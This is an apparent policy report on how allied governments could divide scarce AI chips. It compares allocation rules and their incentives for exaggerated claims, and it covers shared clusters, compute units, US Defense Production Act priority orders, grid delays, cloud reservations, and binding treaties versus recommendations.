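The others can exaggerate too. If all three double their claims, the proportional rule gives each its original share, but the body no longer knows what any of them needs. Under equal losses, the same doubled claims would give A 500,000, B 100,000 and C nothing, although C exaggerated by the same factor as the others.

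Supply chain researchers have analysed the same problem among shops ordering from a supplier. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (Lariviere and Cachon, 1999) found that under proportional or equal-loss division there may be no equilibrium, meaning no set of orders that leaves every buyer content with its own order given the others'. A buyer can then justify an order of any size above its real need. *Cognitive Hierarchy in Capacity Allocation Games* predicts that under proportional division, orders rise as capacity shrinks and as the number of buyers falls. A small alliance in a severe shortage would meet both conditions.

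Capping claims would help a little. Aumann and Maschler note that any part of a claim above the whole estate might reasonably be ignored, since nobody can get more than there is. If the body capped every claim at 600,000 and A and B stayed honest, C could get at most 257,000 under the proportional rule. Without the cap, C could get 517,000 by claiming 5 million.

Equal awards has a more general advantage. Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, assumed that each claimant has an ideal amount and is worse off the further its share moves from that amount in either direction. He then looked for a rule with three properties:

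- efficiency, which in a shortage means that nobody gets more than its ideal amount
- anonymity, which means that the result doesn't depend on who makes which claim
- strategy-proofness, which means that nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do

He proved that only one rule, the uniform rule, has all three. In a shortage, it is the same as constrained equal awards. In the example, the limit is 200,000 chips, and a government that needs more gets 200,000 whether it claims 300,000 or 3 million. A government that needs less already gets its ideal amount, so a larger claim could only bring it chips it doesn't want. Other simple methods lack at least one of the properties. The proportional rule rewards exaggeration. An equal split that ignores claims can leave a government with chips it can't use, and a queue, in which each government takes what it wants until the supply runs out,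 favours whoever is at the front.

People are more honest under the uniform rule, but not reliably so. In *Ordering Behavior and the Impact of Allocation Mechanisms*, Spiliotopoulou, Donohue and Gürbüz studied how shops order from a central warehouse. According to an account by Gürbüz, their laboratory subjects in Amsterdam and Tilburg reported their true demand 45% of the time under the uniform rule, and told smaller lies, compared with less than 10% of the time under the proportional and equal-loss rules. Officials preparing a national claim would have more time and better advice than these subjects, so they might realize sooner that exaggerating doesn't help them, or they might find ways to benefit from it.

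At least three such ways would matter for an alliance. One is to find a use for surplus chips. Suppose C needs only 50,000 chips, so that under equal awards A and B get 275,000 each. If C could rent out chips at a profit, it might claim and receive 200,000, leaving A and B with 200,000 each. This doesn't contradict Sprumont's result, because C's ideal amount would then be the whole supply. But A and B would lose chips to a government that didn't need them for its own work.

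A government that competes with its neighbour in AI may also want extra chips mainly to keep the neighbour from having them. Cho and Tang (2014), in *Capacity Allocation Under Retail Competition*, showed that the uniform rule can fail to stop inflated orders when buyers compete in the same market. They worked out the exact conditions under which it fails and designed a different rule that removes the incentive to inflate orders. Their model assumes that everyone has complete information, which allied governments would not have about one another.

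Thomson notes that governments could also gain under equal awards by splitting their claims. If A appeared as two claimants of 250,000 each, every claimant would get 150,000 and A's total would rise from 200,000 to 300,000. The European Union would therefore do better as 27 claimants than as one. Splitting makes no difference under the proportional rule. Under equal losses, governments gain by merging. B and C would get 300,000 as one claimant, compared with a total of 233,000 separately.

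Claims need checking whatever formula is used, and chipmakers already do some checking. La Opinión's *¿Burbuja de pedidos en RAM?* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reports that Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix ask who the end user is and whether the order size is real. According to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*, a Citi analyst says memory contracts now run for up to five years and require customers to prepay 25 to 30% of the cost.

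Making C prepay for the chips it finally receives wouldn't stop the lie in the example, because C wants all 200,000 of them. The body would have to charge for the claim itself or ask for evidence. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has proposed both after applications to connect to the grid rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year, according to *The AI infrastructure paradox*, a TechRadar opinion article by a broker's technology chief. Developers would pay commitment fees and show that they had money and had started buying equipment. An allocating body could similarly ask for signed power contracts and an approved budget.

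### Other bases for a share

The body could also base shares on something other than claims. The obvious candidates favour different allies:

| Basis | Who gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Past use | Countries with large clusters, above all the United States | Latecomers stay behind |
| Population | India | Chips may go where there is no power or demand for them |
| GDP | The United States, the European Union and Japan | Poorer allies get little |
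| Defence need | Countries with large armed forces | Secrecy makes claims hard to check |
| Financial contribution | Rich governments, including the Gulf states | Access depends on wealth |
| Ability to power the chips | Countries that build quickly, such as the UAE and the United States | Countries with slow permits lose out |

The shares vary greatly depending on the measure used. If the United States and the European Union were the only claimants, the United States would get about 94% of the chips based on the compute each hosted in 2025, roughly 60% based on GDP, and a little over 40% based on population.

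The right basis for calculating shares depends on why the allies are sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three common motives for sharing the benefits of AI: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and geopolitical aims such as stronger partnerships. The growth motive suggests dividing chips by population, with extra weight for poorer members. Self-determination suggests a minimum quantity for every country that lacks its own compute. Geopolitical aims might justify larger shares for countries that contribute most to common defence or guard their chips best. The members would also have to agree on who chooses among these aims.

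A basis can replace claims or limit them. Suppose the body counts only chips that a government can power by the delivery date, and A has power for 250,000. The claims become 250,000, 300,000 and 200,000, and under the proportional rule A gets 200,000, B 240,000 and C 160,000. A's entitlement falls by a third from 300,000, but it could have powered only 250,000 of those chips. Power is a good limit on exaggerated claims because inspectors can visit a substation. It is less suitable as the only basis, since most of the chips would go to countries that already have data centres.

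### The minimum cluster

A developer with too few chips can't finish training a frontier model in time to compete, whereas a factory that gets 5% less copper can still make wire, just roughly 5% less of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) said that large-scale AI work often needed thousands of chips in one cluster. OpenAI's Texas site had about 100,000 chips by December 2025.

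Suppose a frontier run needs 300,000 of the chips in the example for 90 days. Under the proportional rule, A gets exactly enough, and B and C get too few. Equal losses and the Talmud rule also give only A enough chips. Under equal awards, none of the three gets enough, even though the 600,000 chips would be enough for two runs at once.

This minimum depends partly on how long a government can wait for training to finish. At the same efficiency, B could do the same computation on its proportional share of 180,000 chips in 150 days, and C could do it on 120,000 in 225 days. Smaller shares are also useful for serving users, adapting existing models and training specialised ones. An alliance that mainly wanted chips for these purposes could divide them much as the Conference divided copper.

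The minimum also weakens Sprumont's argument for equal awards. A government that has to pay for its chips might prefer 300,000 to none, but prefer none to 150,000. Sprumont's assumption rules out such preferences, in which a bad outcome lies between two better ones. Massó and Neme, in *Maximal domain of preferences in the division problem*, studied how far preferences can depart from this assumption while a rule with similar properties still exists. The practical problem for an alliance is that an honest claim is of little help if the resulting share is too small to use.

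Thomson describes research on goods that come only in whole units, where a rule can divide chances instead of quantities. If the useful unit is a cluster of 300,000 chips, the allies have two to share. A could take one, and a draw could give B a 60% chance of the other and C a 40% chance. Over many draws, the averages would equal the proportional shares. When C won, it would get more than it claimed, but its claim was too small for a frontier run. A minister who lost the draw would find it hard to explain at home, and the allies could avoid the gamble by sharing time on a cluster.

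### Taking turns on one cluster

The three governments could put all 600,000 chips in one cluster and take turns using it. Under the proportional shares, A would have it for 6 months a year, B for 3.6 and C for 2.4. Each would get the same number of chip-hours a year as from its own chips, but in a shorter period. If the larger cluster worked as efficiently, C could finish the frontier run in 45 days instead of 225 and have four weeks of its turn left.

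The order of turns would probably cause the first dispute. If A goes first and C last, C waits 9.6 months. Reversing the order each year would give C two turns in a row and make A wait a year between its turns. A developer can save a partly trained model and resume later, so turns could be made shorter to reduce the waiting, but staff would lose time at every handover.

Dividing the cluster in half might work better. A could use one half all year, while B used the other half for 7.2 months and C used it for 4.8. The proportional shares stay the same, every turn is long enough for a 90-day run on 300,000 chips, and A never has to wait.

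As the chips age, a late turn becomes worth less, because competitors will have bought more and better chips even though the cluster still runs as fast as it did in January. Suppose that competitors' computing power triples during the year, and that the value of time on the shared cluster falls in proportion. Under the simple schedule, C starts after 9.6 months, when an hour on the cluster is worth only about 42% of what it was in January. To give A, B and C, in that order, turns worth 50%, 30% and 20% of the year's total value, the turns would have to last about 4.4, 3.9 and 3.7 months. C's turn would be over 50% longer than the 2.4 months it gets under the simple schedule. The calculation depends on a guess about how fast competitors' computing power will grow, and A would argue for a lower estimate than C would.

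Trust is harder to put into a formula. The government that hosts the cluster could refuse to hand it over at the end of its turn, perhaps citing an emergency. Having the host go last would be safer, because it could then cheat only by interrupting another government's run. Every user would also want proof that the previous user had left no spying software behind, and that the operators couldn't copy its data or model.

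The members could avoid taking turns by training one model together, as several of the joint projects propose. They would then have to agree on its design and on how each member could use it. Taking turns suits governments that want separate models and trust one another enough to share a building.

### Which unit to use

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms partly because it is easy to measure. Chips of one type are easy to count, but a body that divides several types has to decide how many old chips equal a new one.

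Suppose that 100,000 of the 600,000 chips are a new type with three times the computing power of an H100, and the rest are H100s. If the body counts chips, A's half is 300,000, but the computing power of that half depends heavily on how many of the chips are new. If the body counts H100-equivalents instead, the total supply is 800,000 and A's half is 400,000. A could reach this with 100,000 new chips and 100,000 H100s, which is a third fewer chips than it would get under the first method.

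H100-equivalents don't count memory or the links between chips, so they may undervalue an older chip with plenty of memory that would suit a government with many users to serve. The total processing performance (TPP) measure in American export rules also omits both. Megawatts are easy to meter from outside, but newer chips do more computation with the same electricity, so governments with the newest chips would get the most computation from each megawatt. An entitlement in dollars would buy less compute whenever prices rose.

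H100-equivalents are probably the least bad unit for dividing new chips, with a separate figure for chips that can work together in one cluster. For a shared cluster, the unit should be an uninterrupted block of time on a stated number of chips. The body should publish its conversion table before governments submit their claims, because otherwise each government would argue for the rates that favored the chips it expected to get.

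### How often to revise the shares

The Conference set most of its allocations by the quarter. This would suit chip deliveries, because supply forecasts change from month to month, but not data centres, which take years to build. A government can't easily borrow money to build one when its right to the chips that would fill it expires in three months.

Frequent revision might also encourage exaggeration. In the experiments that Gürbüz describes, subjects misreported by larger amounts as the rounds went on, and they reacted most strongly to the latest gap between what they ordered and received. If the new shares depended on recent use, governments would have a reason to buy chips early and keep them busy with unimportant work. An old base year would avoid this, but a country that had no large cluster that year would keep one of the smallest shares.

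The body could fix percentages for two years and convert them into numbers of chips each quarter. It could also keep a small reserve for mistakes and new members. If it held back 5% of 600,000 chips, or 30,000, shares of 50%, 30% and 20% of the rest would give member A 285,000, member B 171,000 and member C 114,000.

The body would also need a procedure for supply shortfalls in the middle of a quarter. Suppose it has already recommended shares of 600,000 chips when the factories report that they can deliver only 300,000. It could start again from the original claims, or treat the recommended entitlements as the new claims and divide those. Both methods give the same shares under the proportional, equal-awards and equal-losses rules, but not under the Talmud rule. There, starting again gives each government 100,000 chips, while dividing the earlier entitlements gives A 175,000, B 75,000 and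 C 50,000. A would insist on the second method and the others on the first, so a body that used the Talmud rule would have to choose a method before any delivery fell short.

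## How a recommended share becomes installed chips

Suppose an allocating body recommends that Germany get 80,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2027. If each new chip has twice the computing power of an H100, that means 40,000 chips. The recommendation goes to governments, but companies own the factories, the chips and most of the data centres. Seven steps must follow before the chips are in use, and someone can block each one.

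| Step | Who can stop it | What governs it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance by the supplier state | The US government; Taiwan or South Korea for what their factories make | A political decision, with no legal duty |
| Export licence | The US Bureau of Industry and Security, if the buyer needs a licence | US export rules |
| Place in the order book | The chip designer, TSMC, the memory makers | Supply contracts, or a priority-order law |
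| Purchase and finance | The recipient's parliament or finance ministry, the company buying the chips, its lenders | Budget and procurement law; loan agreements |
| Delivery | The seller, server assemblers, customs officials | The sales contract and customs law |
| Power connection | The grid operator, planning authorities, courts | Energy and planning law; the connection agreement |
| Operation | The data-centre operator, the host government | The hosting or cloud contract; any licence conditions |

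In 1951, the American office that controlled sulphur exports could apply the Conference's recommendations directly to shipments. Today, Washington could fully accept a recommended share of chips for Germany and still have no export licence to issue, because close allies don't need one. Refusing licences to other buyers would free some chips, but they would go to the next buyer in the seller's queue. In March 2026, Nvidia moved capacity from the H200 to chips that, as CNAS notes, OpenAI, Google and other American firms had already ordered.

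Getting a place in the order book is the hardest step for a close ally. According to CNAS, long contracts often tie up wafer and memory capacity so completely that more is "unavailable at any price". TSMC also reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady demand, such as Apple, even when they pay less. Customers had booked all the output of TSMC's planned fourth Arizona factory before construction began. To supply Germany, Nvidia would probably have to delay chips it had promised to another customer.

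Germany would also need a buyer. The government could buy the chips itself, if parliament approved the money, or find a company willing to. Most of the borrowing would be for the chips, because computer equipment makes up about 80% of the capital cost of an AI data centre, according to a Bank of America estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Borrowers often have to arrange loans well in advance, and a long delay can force them to renegotiate or end the deal. A lender would be wary of an entitlement that expired in three months.

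### Rated orders in the United States

The strongest tool for moving an order up the queue is the US Defense Production Act of 1950, whose renewal let the United States keep working through the Conference in 1952. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* explains that Title I lets the government put a priority rating on a contract and set its delivery date. A company must accept a rated order and fill it before unrated ones, and it passes the rating on to its own American suppliers. The Act protects the company from damages if complying delays other customers' orders.

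In the earlier example, a chipmaker had promised 850,000 of its million H100-equivalents to a few cloud companies. A rated order for Germany's 80,000 would go ahead of all their orders. The cloud companies would wait longer and could not successfully sue the chipmaker over the delay.

The government would first have to connect the order to national defence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that meeting defence needs in any other way would threaten serious disruption and "appreciable hardship" in the civilian market. The statute requires these findings when the government controls the general distribution of a material, and dividing chips among allies might well count. Its definition of national defence includes military or critical-infrastructure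 help to foreign countries. A government lawyer could argue that an allied data centre qualifies, but no public case has tested the argument.

The Act has no legal force outside the United States. A rating on Nvidia's order can change which customer gets the next finished chip, but it can't compel TSMC's factories in Taiwan or SK Hynix's in South Korea to make more. TSMC makes advanced chips in Arizona, where American law applies, but it packages them in Asia.

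An allied scheme would also rely on a law that keeps coming up for renewal. Taxpayers for Common Sense, an American budget watchdog, counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. Most of the Act's powers were then due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft extension, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), would move the expiry date to 11 December. President Trump signed the extension in early September, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defence production among the powers it covers.

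A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 but narrow Title I. The president could use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, so a chip shortage would not qualify unless the president declared it a national emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but as of August the Senate had no matching bill.

No administration is publicly known to have used the Act to direct AI chips to a buyer. The Congressional Research Service describes recent uses for vaccines, medical supplies, munitions, minerals and energy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used another part of the Act to collect information about large training runs and clusters, and this did not affect who got chips. But the Defense Department routinely rates orders, so some of the American military's orders for AI chips may have been rated without a public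 announcement.

In late November 2026, the Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials had considered using the Act to reinstate Jensen Huang as head of Nvidia. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*, the law doesn't let a president change a private company's management, but an administration official said it could force Nvidia to shift production. An allied committee would have to expect that Washington, if it used this power, would put American orders first.

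The Act also allows voluntary agreements, which let companies coordinate in ways that might otherwise break antitrust or contract law, as The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* explains. Chip designers and cloud companies could use one to agree how to make room for allied orders without the government compelling them. Such agreements suit a system of recommendations better than rated orders do, but they are slow to set up. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing as Iran war* reports that President Trump invoked this power for munitions in June 2026. The official responsible said he had been working towards an agreement since about the previous September.

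### Priority powers in Europe and Asia

The European Chips Act of 2023 also allows priority-rated orders, but only in a crisis. The Council, which represents the member governments, must first declare a crisis stage because a chip shortage is seriously harming critical sectors such as energy, health or defence. The European Commission can then order some chip factories to put particular products ahead of their existing contracts. The power covers factories with a special status under the Act and others that accepted the possibility of such orders in return for public money.

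This would not produce many AI chips, because Europe has no factory that makes the most advanced ones. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden, for example, is designed for 12-nanometre and older processes. The Commission began consulting on a revision of the Act in September 2025. A revision could make the crisis powers easier to use, but they would still apply only to the factories Europe has.

Japan relies more on conditions attached to subsidies. Chipmakers that take public money for a new plant promise to keep producing there for at least ten years and to raise output when supplies are tight. South Korea's price stabilisation law lets the government direct the production and sale of scarce goods, as it did with face masks in 2020 and with urea solution, which diesel vehicles need, in 2021. Seoul would be more likely to use the law to keep memory chips for Korean buyers than to send them to Germany.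 Taiwan can requisition goods under its mobilisation law, which is meant for war and similar emergencies. None of the three is publicly known to have used such powers to allocate AI chips.

Governments have tried asking chipmakers for priority. During the pandemic, carmakers cancelled chip orders and lost their places in the queue when demand returned. CNAS estimates that the industry lost $210 billion in 2021. In January of that year, Germany's economy minister, Peter Altmaier, wrote to his Taiwanese counterpart to ask for help getting car chips from TSMC. TSMC told the Taiwanese government that it would give priority to car chips if it could increase its capacity further. It did not offer to take chips from other customers, even though the Taiwanese government, which had more influence over TSMC than any other government, supported Germany's request.

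### Allied priority by non-binding promise

Allies can already ask the United States for priority. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, lists Security of Supply Arrangements with 18 countries, including Germany, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom, but not France or Taiwan. Canada has a similar memorandum with the Commerce Department. Under the arrangements, each side promises to help the other get defence goods quickly, but the promises are "non-binding and confer no legal obligations", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security of Supply Arrangements (SOSAs)* (2021).

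Suppose the German defence ministry has ordered chips from an American company and delivery is falling behind schedule. The ministry can ask the Department of War's industrial policy office for priority. Under the Danish arrangement, the Department of War acts on such requests and the Commerce Department rules on them, according to the International Trade Administration. The US government is free to refuse, but if both departments agree, the order can get a rating under the Defense Production Act, and the company must then fill it ahead of unrated orders.

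Requests in the other direction have less force. Companies in partner countries can join a voluntary code of conduct and agree to make "every reasonable effort" to give American defence orders priority. If a company hasn't joined, the Department of War asks its country's defence ministry to persuade it to join or to help in some other way. The department lists codes for seven countries, all European. South Korea, which makes much of the memory in AI chips, has an arrangement but no listed code. So an American request for memory from Samsung or SK Hynix would depend on what the Korean government could persuade them to do.

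The Congressional Research Service warned that a partner's companies might benefit from American priority and then ignore American requests in an emergency, and suggested that Congress could suspend an arrangement if they did. An allied committee could similarly withdraw priority from a government that held back its own exports. But this would do little to restrain the United States, which grants most of the priority that matters for chips.

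The number of arrangements has grown from 8 in 2021 to 18, so governments evidently find such promises worth making. Neither the department's public list nor the Congressional Research Service's briefing includes how many requests allies have made or how often the United States has granted them, so the growth is poor evidence that the promises would hold in a severe shortage.

The arrangements also cover less than an allocating body would need. They are for defence, so a cluster for the German armed forces would fit much better than one for a university. They help only with orders already placed, and they don't settle how much each ally should get. If Germany and Japan both had orders with the same rating, the American regulations would put the one with the earlier delivery date first. An allocating body could recommend a limit on how many chips each government may request priority for. Without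 a limit, every ally could request a rating for everything, and a rating would no longer move any order up the queue.

### Time to power

Even a rated order is useless without a site ready to run the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the median time from approval to the start of operation is 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany. At that pace, a project approved in January 2027 would start running in January 2029 in the United States and in July 2030 in Germany. The estimates leave out early planning and land permits, and the financial model allows another year after the start of operation to bring the whole site into use. The researchers based the estimates partly on announced projects and their own judgement, so the gap between the countries is more reliable than any particular month.

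Germany's entitlement for early 2027 would expire more than three years before such a site opened. Even if the body fixed percentages for two years, as suggested earlier, a German site approved on the first day would open 18 months after those percentages expired.

Buying the chips and storing them would be worse. The chips would be over three years old when they started work, and in the financial model owners replace chips after four. OpenAI's Texas site uses about 2 kilowatts for each chip, so 40,000 similar chips would need about 80 megawatts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month once it reaches full capacity, so the owner of the stored chips would forgo about $160 million in the first month alone. Meanwhile, other countries would have to do without the chips.

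Some routes are faster. A data centre can generate its own electricity, usually from natural gas, while it waits for a grid connection. OpenAI's Texas site, which relied partly on this approach, got its first 147 megawatts running in 13 months, and the German chips would need less power than that. But generating equipment typically takes one to two years to get, and GE Vernova, a major turbine maker, is sold out through 2028. Governments can also prepare sites before they have chips. France has identified four sites near power stations that it says can be connected to the grid almost immediately. An existing data centre could also replace its old chips with new ones and keep the same power supply, though many older buildings would need better cooling.

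An allocating body should ask when a site will have power before recommending chips for it. It could then give Germany a provisional share for the quarter in which the site is due to open and confirm the number about a year ahead. A lender could plan around that date. If construction slipped, the share would be delayed too, and other members could use the chips in the meantime.

### Reserving cloud capacity

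Germany could also get computing time through a cloud reservation, without moving any chips. The provider keeps a stated number of chips available to one customer for a fixed period, and the customer pays whether or not it uses them. The body might recommend that the United States help Germany reserve 40,000 chips for 90 days. The U.S. government could buy the time itself or ask cloud companies to offer it.

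The reservation comes to 86.4 million chip-hours. It would cost about $900 million at $10.50 an hour, the lowest public price for a GB200 in May 2026 according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. It would cost about half that at roughly $5 an hour, the Silicon Data index price for the related B200 in March. At either price, Germany could do a training run of about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP as soon as a provider had the chips free, instead of waiting until 2030.

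The weakness is that Germany would depend on both the provider and the host government. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list reasons why either might restrict access, including sanctions, export controls, company policy changes, a wish to raise prices, or a decision to use scarce capacity for something else. American export controls cut off allied users' access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

The Defense Production Act could make this worse, because Title I covers services as well as goods. If an American agency placed a rated order for cloud computing, the provider might have to serve the agency before Germany, and Germany might have no claim for damages. No public case has tested this for cloud services either.

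Germany could limit the damage by regularly saving the partly trained model and storing copies at home, or by reserving capacity in two countries. It could also insist on notice before a cut-off, though a government that claimed an emergency might not give any. Germany would have more control if the data centre were on its own soil, since it could inspect and tax the site and negotiate with an owner who had invested there. It would still depend on other countries, because an American company might own the hardware, and the chips would need foreign parts and software.

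Reserved cluster time makes most sense as a temporary arrangement. Germany could take its share this way until its own site had power, and then switch to chips. Reserved time would suit training runs that last a few months, but not military work that has to continue during a dispute with the cluster's host.

### Unused shares

A recommended share doesn't reserve any chips. If Germany can't use its 80,000, the seller will offer them to the next customer, most likely a large American cloud company. Without a rule for returning shares, the allies that wait longest for electricity would lose chips to the buyers that already have the most.

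The simplest rule is for a government to return early any chips it cannot power. In the example with three governments, A was due 300,000 chips, B 180,000 and C 120,000. If C had power for only 60,000, it would return the other 60,000. Dividing these between A and B in proportion to their entitlements would give A 37,500 more and B 22,500 more, and neither would exceed its claim. C would have to tell the body before the seller assigned the chips, probably at least three months before delivery.

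C also needs a reason to admit that it isn't ready. It would be tempted to accept the chips and store them in a warehouse if returning them reduced its later shares. If returning them carried no penalty, it could claim far too many each time and decide later how many to keep. A deposit would discourage both if the body refunded it in full for an early return and kept it for a late one. Charging seems to work for grid connections, since industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data-centre power requests disappear when developers have to pay.

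Lending sounds fairer to a country with slow construction, but repayment is hard to settle. Germany's 80,000 H100-equivalents are 8% of a quarterly supply of one million. If supply tripled every year, it would reach 27 million a quarter after three years. Repaying 80,000 then would give Germany only 0.3% of the supply, while repaying 8% would take over two million. Germany would reject the first offer and the borrower the second. The borrower could avoid this dispute by installing the chips at once and giving Germany part of their computing time until the German site opened.

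Members could also sell their entitlements. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest letting companies trade places in the queue for grid connections, so that power goes to the most valuable projects. Selling chip entitlements would direct chips in the same way, and it would pay Germany something for a share it couldn't use. But a right to sell at a profit would encourage governments to claim chips they never meant to install, and the richest members could buy up the other members' shares.

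A cap on resale prices would reduce the profit, though governments could get around it by asking for favours instead of money, much as Britain offered tin and aluminium for American steel in 1952. The body could at least require members to report every transfer and its terms. A transfer would still need the seller's consent if the supply contract named the buyer, and a new export licence if exports to the receiving country required one. Getting consent and a licence takes time, so a government that learned in the last week of a quarter that its site wasn't ready would probably be too late to lend or sell anything.

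## Binding treaties and recommendations compared

A treaty could oblige the United States to help Germany obtain the 80,000 H100-equivalents, whereas a recommendation would leave it free to do nothing. Even with a treaty, Germany would still need a seller, money and a powered building.

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) defines hard law as precise, legally binding obligations that a third party has authority to interpret and implement. An agreement becomes softer as it loses any of these features. The Pax Silica declarations are soft in every respect, while the International Materials Conference recommended precise tonnages that were not binding. An allied body could recommend equally precise chip allocations without a treaty.

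| | Binding treaty | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Often years, unless signatories apply it before ratifying | Weeks or months, once members agree on a procedure |
| Ratification | Usually needs a legislature's approval | Usually none, but spending and priority orders still need domestic authority |
| Depth of commitment | Can support large sacrifices if breaking it is costly | Works most easily when sacrifices are small |
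| Members | Doubtful states stay out or attach reservations | Doubtful states can join and refuse particular proposals |
| Flexibility | Slow to amend, though members can often change technical annexes by vote | Can change every quarter |
| Secrecy | Main obligations are usually public | Figures and objections can stay confidential |
| Remedies | Legal claims, arbitration if the treaty provides for it, lawful retaliation | Complaints and the withdrawal of voluntary favours |
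| Exit | Formal notice, often with a waiting period | A government stops following the advice |

### Why governments avoid binding themselves

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that states choose informal agreements to avoid visible pledges and ratification fights, to settle matters quickly and quietly, and to be able to change or renounce the deal later. He thinks states use them for important matters too, since an informal agreement ended the Cuban missile crisis. States make treaties when they want to stake their reputation on a promise.

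The most obvious advantage of a recommendation over a treaty is that it takes less time to agree. Chayes and Chayes (1993) note in *On Compliance* that governments first met about the ozone layer in 1977 and adopted a convention eight years later. Negotiations on the law of the sea took more than ten years, and then a new American administration rejected the result. A chip treaty that took as long as either would probably come too late for the present shortage.

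In the United States, a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Senate approved only 19 during the Obama administration, according to *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*. Presidents can avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, usually with authority from Congress. Such agreements also count as treaties under international law. A binding chip agreement might not need that Senate vote, but Congress might still have to provide money or new powers over companies.

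An informal US promise not to undercut the SALT II arms treaty had some effect for about five years, although nobody could be sure exactly what it covered. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1979, but the US never ratified it. In 1981 the State Department said that the United States would not undercut the treaty if the Soviet Union did the same. The Reagan administration argued about this promise for another year before the president endorsed it in public, and he left unclear which parts of the treaty he would observe. He repeated the promise in 1985 while accusing the Soviet Union of violations, then abandoned the treaty's limits in 1986.

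A count of international institutions by Biersteker (2021) shows that informal bodies have become much more common since the 1990s. Vabulas (2014) argues that they can replace formal organisations when states want speed, flexibility, ambiguity or weaker enforcement. Informal bodies can also work alongside formal ones when states are unsure what others want, by giving governments a low-risk place to find a solution. Both reasons apply to chips, because supply forecasts keep changing and most allies haven't said how much compute they need.

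The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that AI treaties will be impossible on many issues in the short and medium term, so non-binding agreements will have to come first. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* notes a shift in American policy towards non-binding agreements.

The main drawback of a recommendation is that it is less credible than a treaty. Verdier points out in *The dilemma of informal governance* that a reliable partner has no good way to prove itself in an informal arrangement. In a formal one, it can put political effort into ratification or accept a commitment that would be damaging to break. One American administration might fully intend to respect Germany's share while another plans to drop it as soon as American companies complain, and both could welcome the recommendation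 in the same words. A German lender financing a data centre that may take 42 months to build couldn't tell which kind of administration it was dealing with.

Guzman finds it puzzling that states so often leave out the monitoring and dispute clauses that would make their promises more believable. One reason may be that penalties between states usually hurt both sides. If the United States withheld chips and Japan responded by withholding chipmaking chemicals, Japan would still have no chips, and factories that served both countries might stop. Governments that expect to break a promise occasionally may prefer an agreement under which neither side has to retaliate.

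### What good compliance can hide

Chayes and Chayes argue that governments tend to keep their treaties, and that most failures to do so aren't deliberate. The text may be ambiguous, the state may lack the money or staff to comply, or conditions may have changed. They admit that nobody can prove this statistically, but defend it as a working assumption for three reasons. Officials follow rules because they have little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of each one. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and feel obliged to keep them.

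Part of this reasoning applies to recommendations. An official who has to divide scarce exports may welcome a figure that other governments have already discussed, and the American office that controlled sulphur exports in 1951 did use the Conference's figures. But the sense of obligation is weaker without a treaty. Chayes and Chayes give the example of a Soviet missile defence system, which would have led to an American military or political response even if there had been no Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Because building one would have breached the treaty, it would also have threatened cooperation on everything else.

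Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states may comply because they promise so little. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and concludes that orchestras don't need rehearsals, when the orchestra that rehearses less has switched to easier music. Compliance rates don't measure what they call depth, which is how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

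Their model has two countries that each start with a 100% tariff. Either could gain for a while by keeping its tariff high after the other had cut. A 5% reduction is stable if the victim punishes cheating by raising its tariff for two periods. The largest stable reduction, about 37%, requires the victim to retaliate forever. With larger reductions, a country would gain more from cheating than it would lose from any available punishment. The numbers depend on the invented payoffs, but the general result is that deeper promises need stronger enforcement whenever states can gain by cheating.

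Downs and colleagues give several examples of high compliance with shallow agreements. SALT II would have let each side's nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70%, which makes it less surprising that both governments could accept the limits of an unratified treaty. Most cuts in the gases covered by the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer came before it was ratified. But in world trade, governments made deeper promises in the 1990s and strengthened enforcement at the same time. Under the older trade agreement, a losing country could veto a ruling against it, whereas the World Trade Organization (WTO) adopts rulings unless every member agrees to reject them.

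Some evidence points the other way. The START treaty cut the nuclear warheads it covered by 40% with no real provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so its earlier arms production is a poor guide to what it would have built without the treaty. They may be right, but their reply also shows how hard it is to measure a treaty's depth. Chayes and Chayes had already suggested another difficulty in 1993, which is that governments discover and change their interests while they negotiate. If years of talks had persuaded companies and ministries to cut emissions early, some cuts made before ratification would still be due to the Montreal Protocol.

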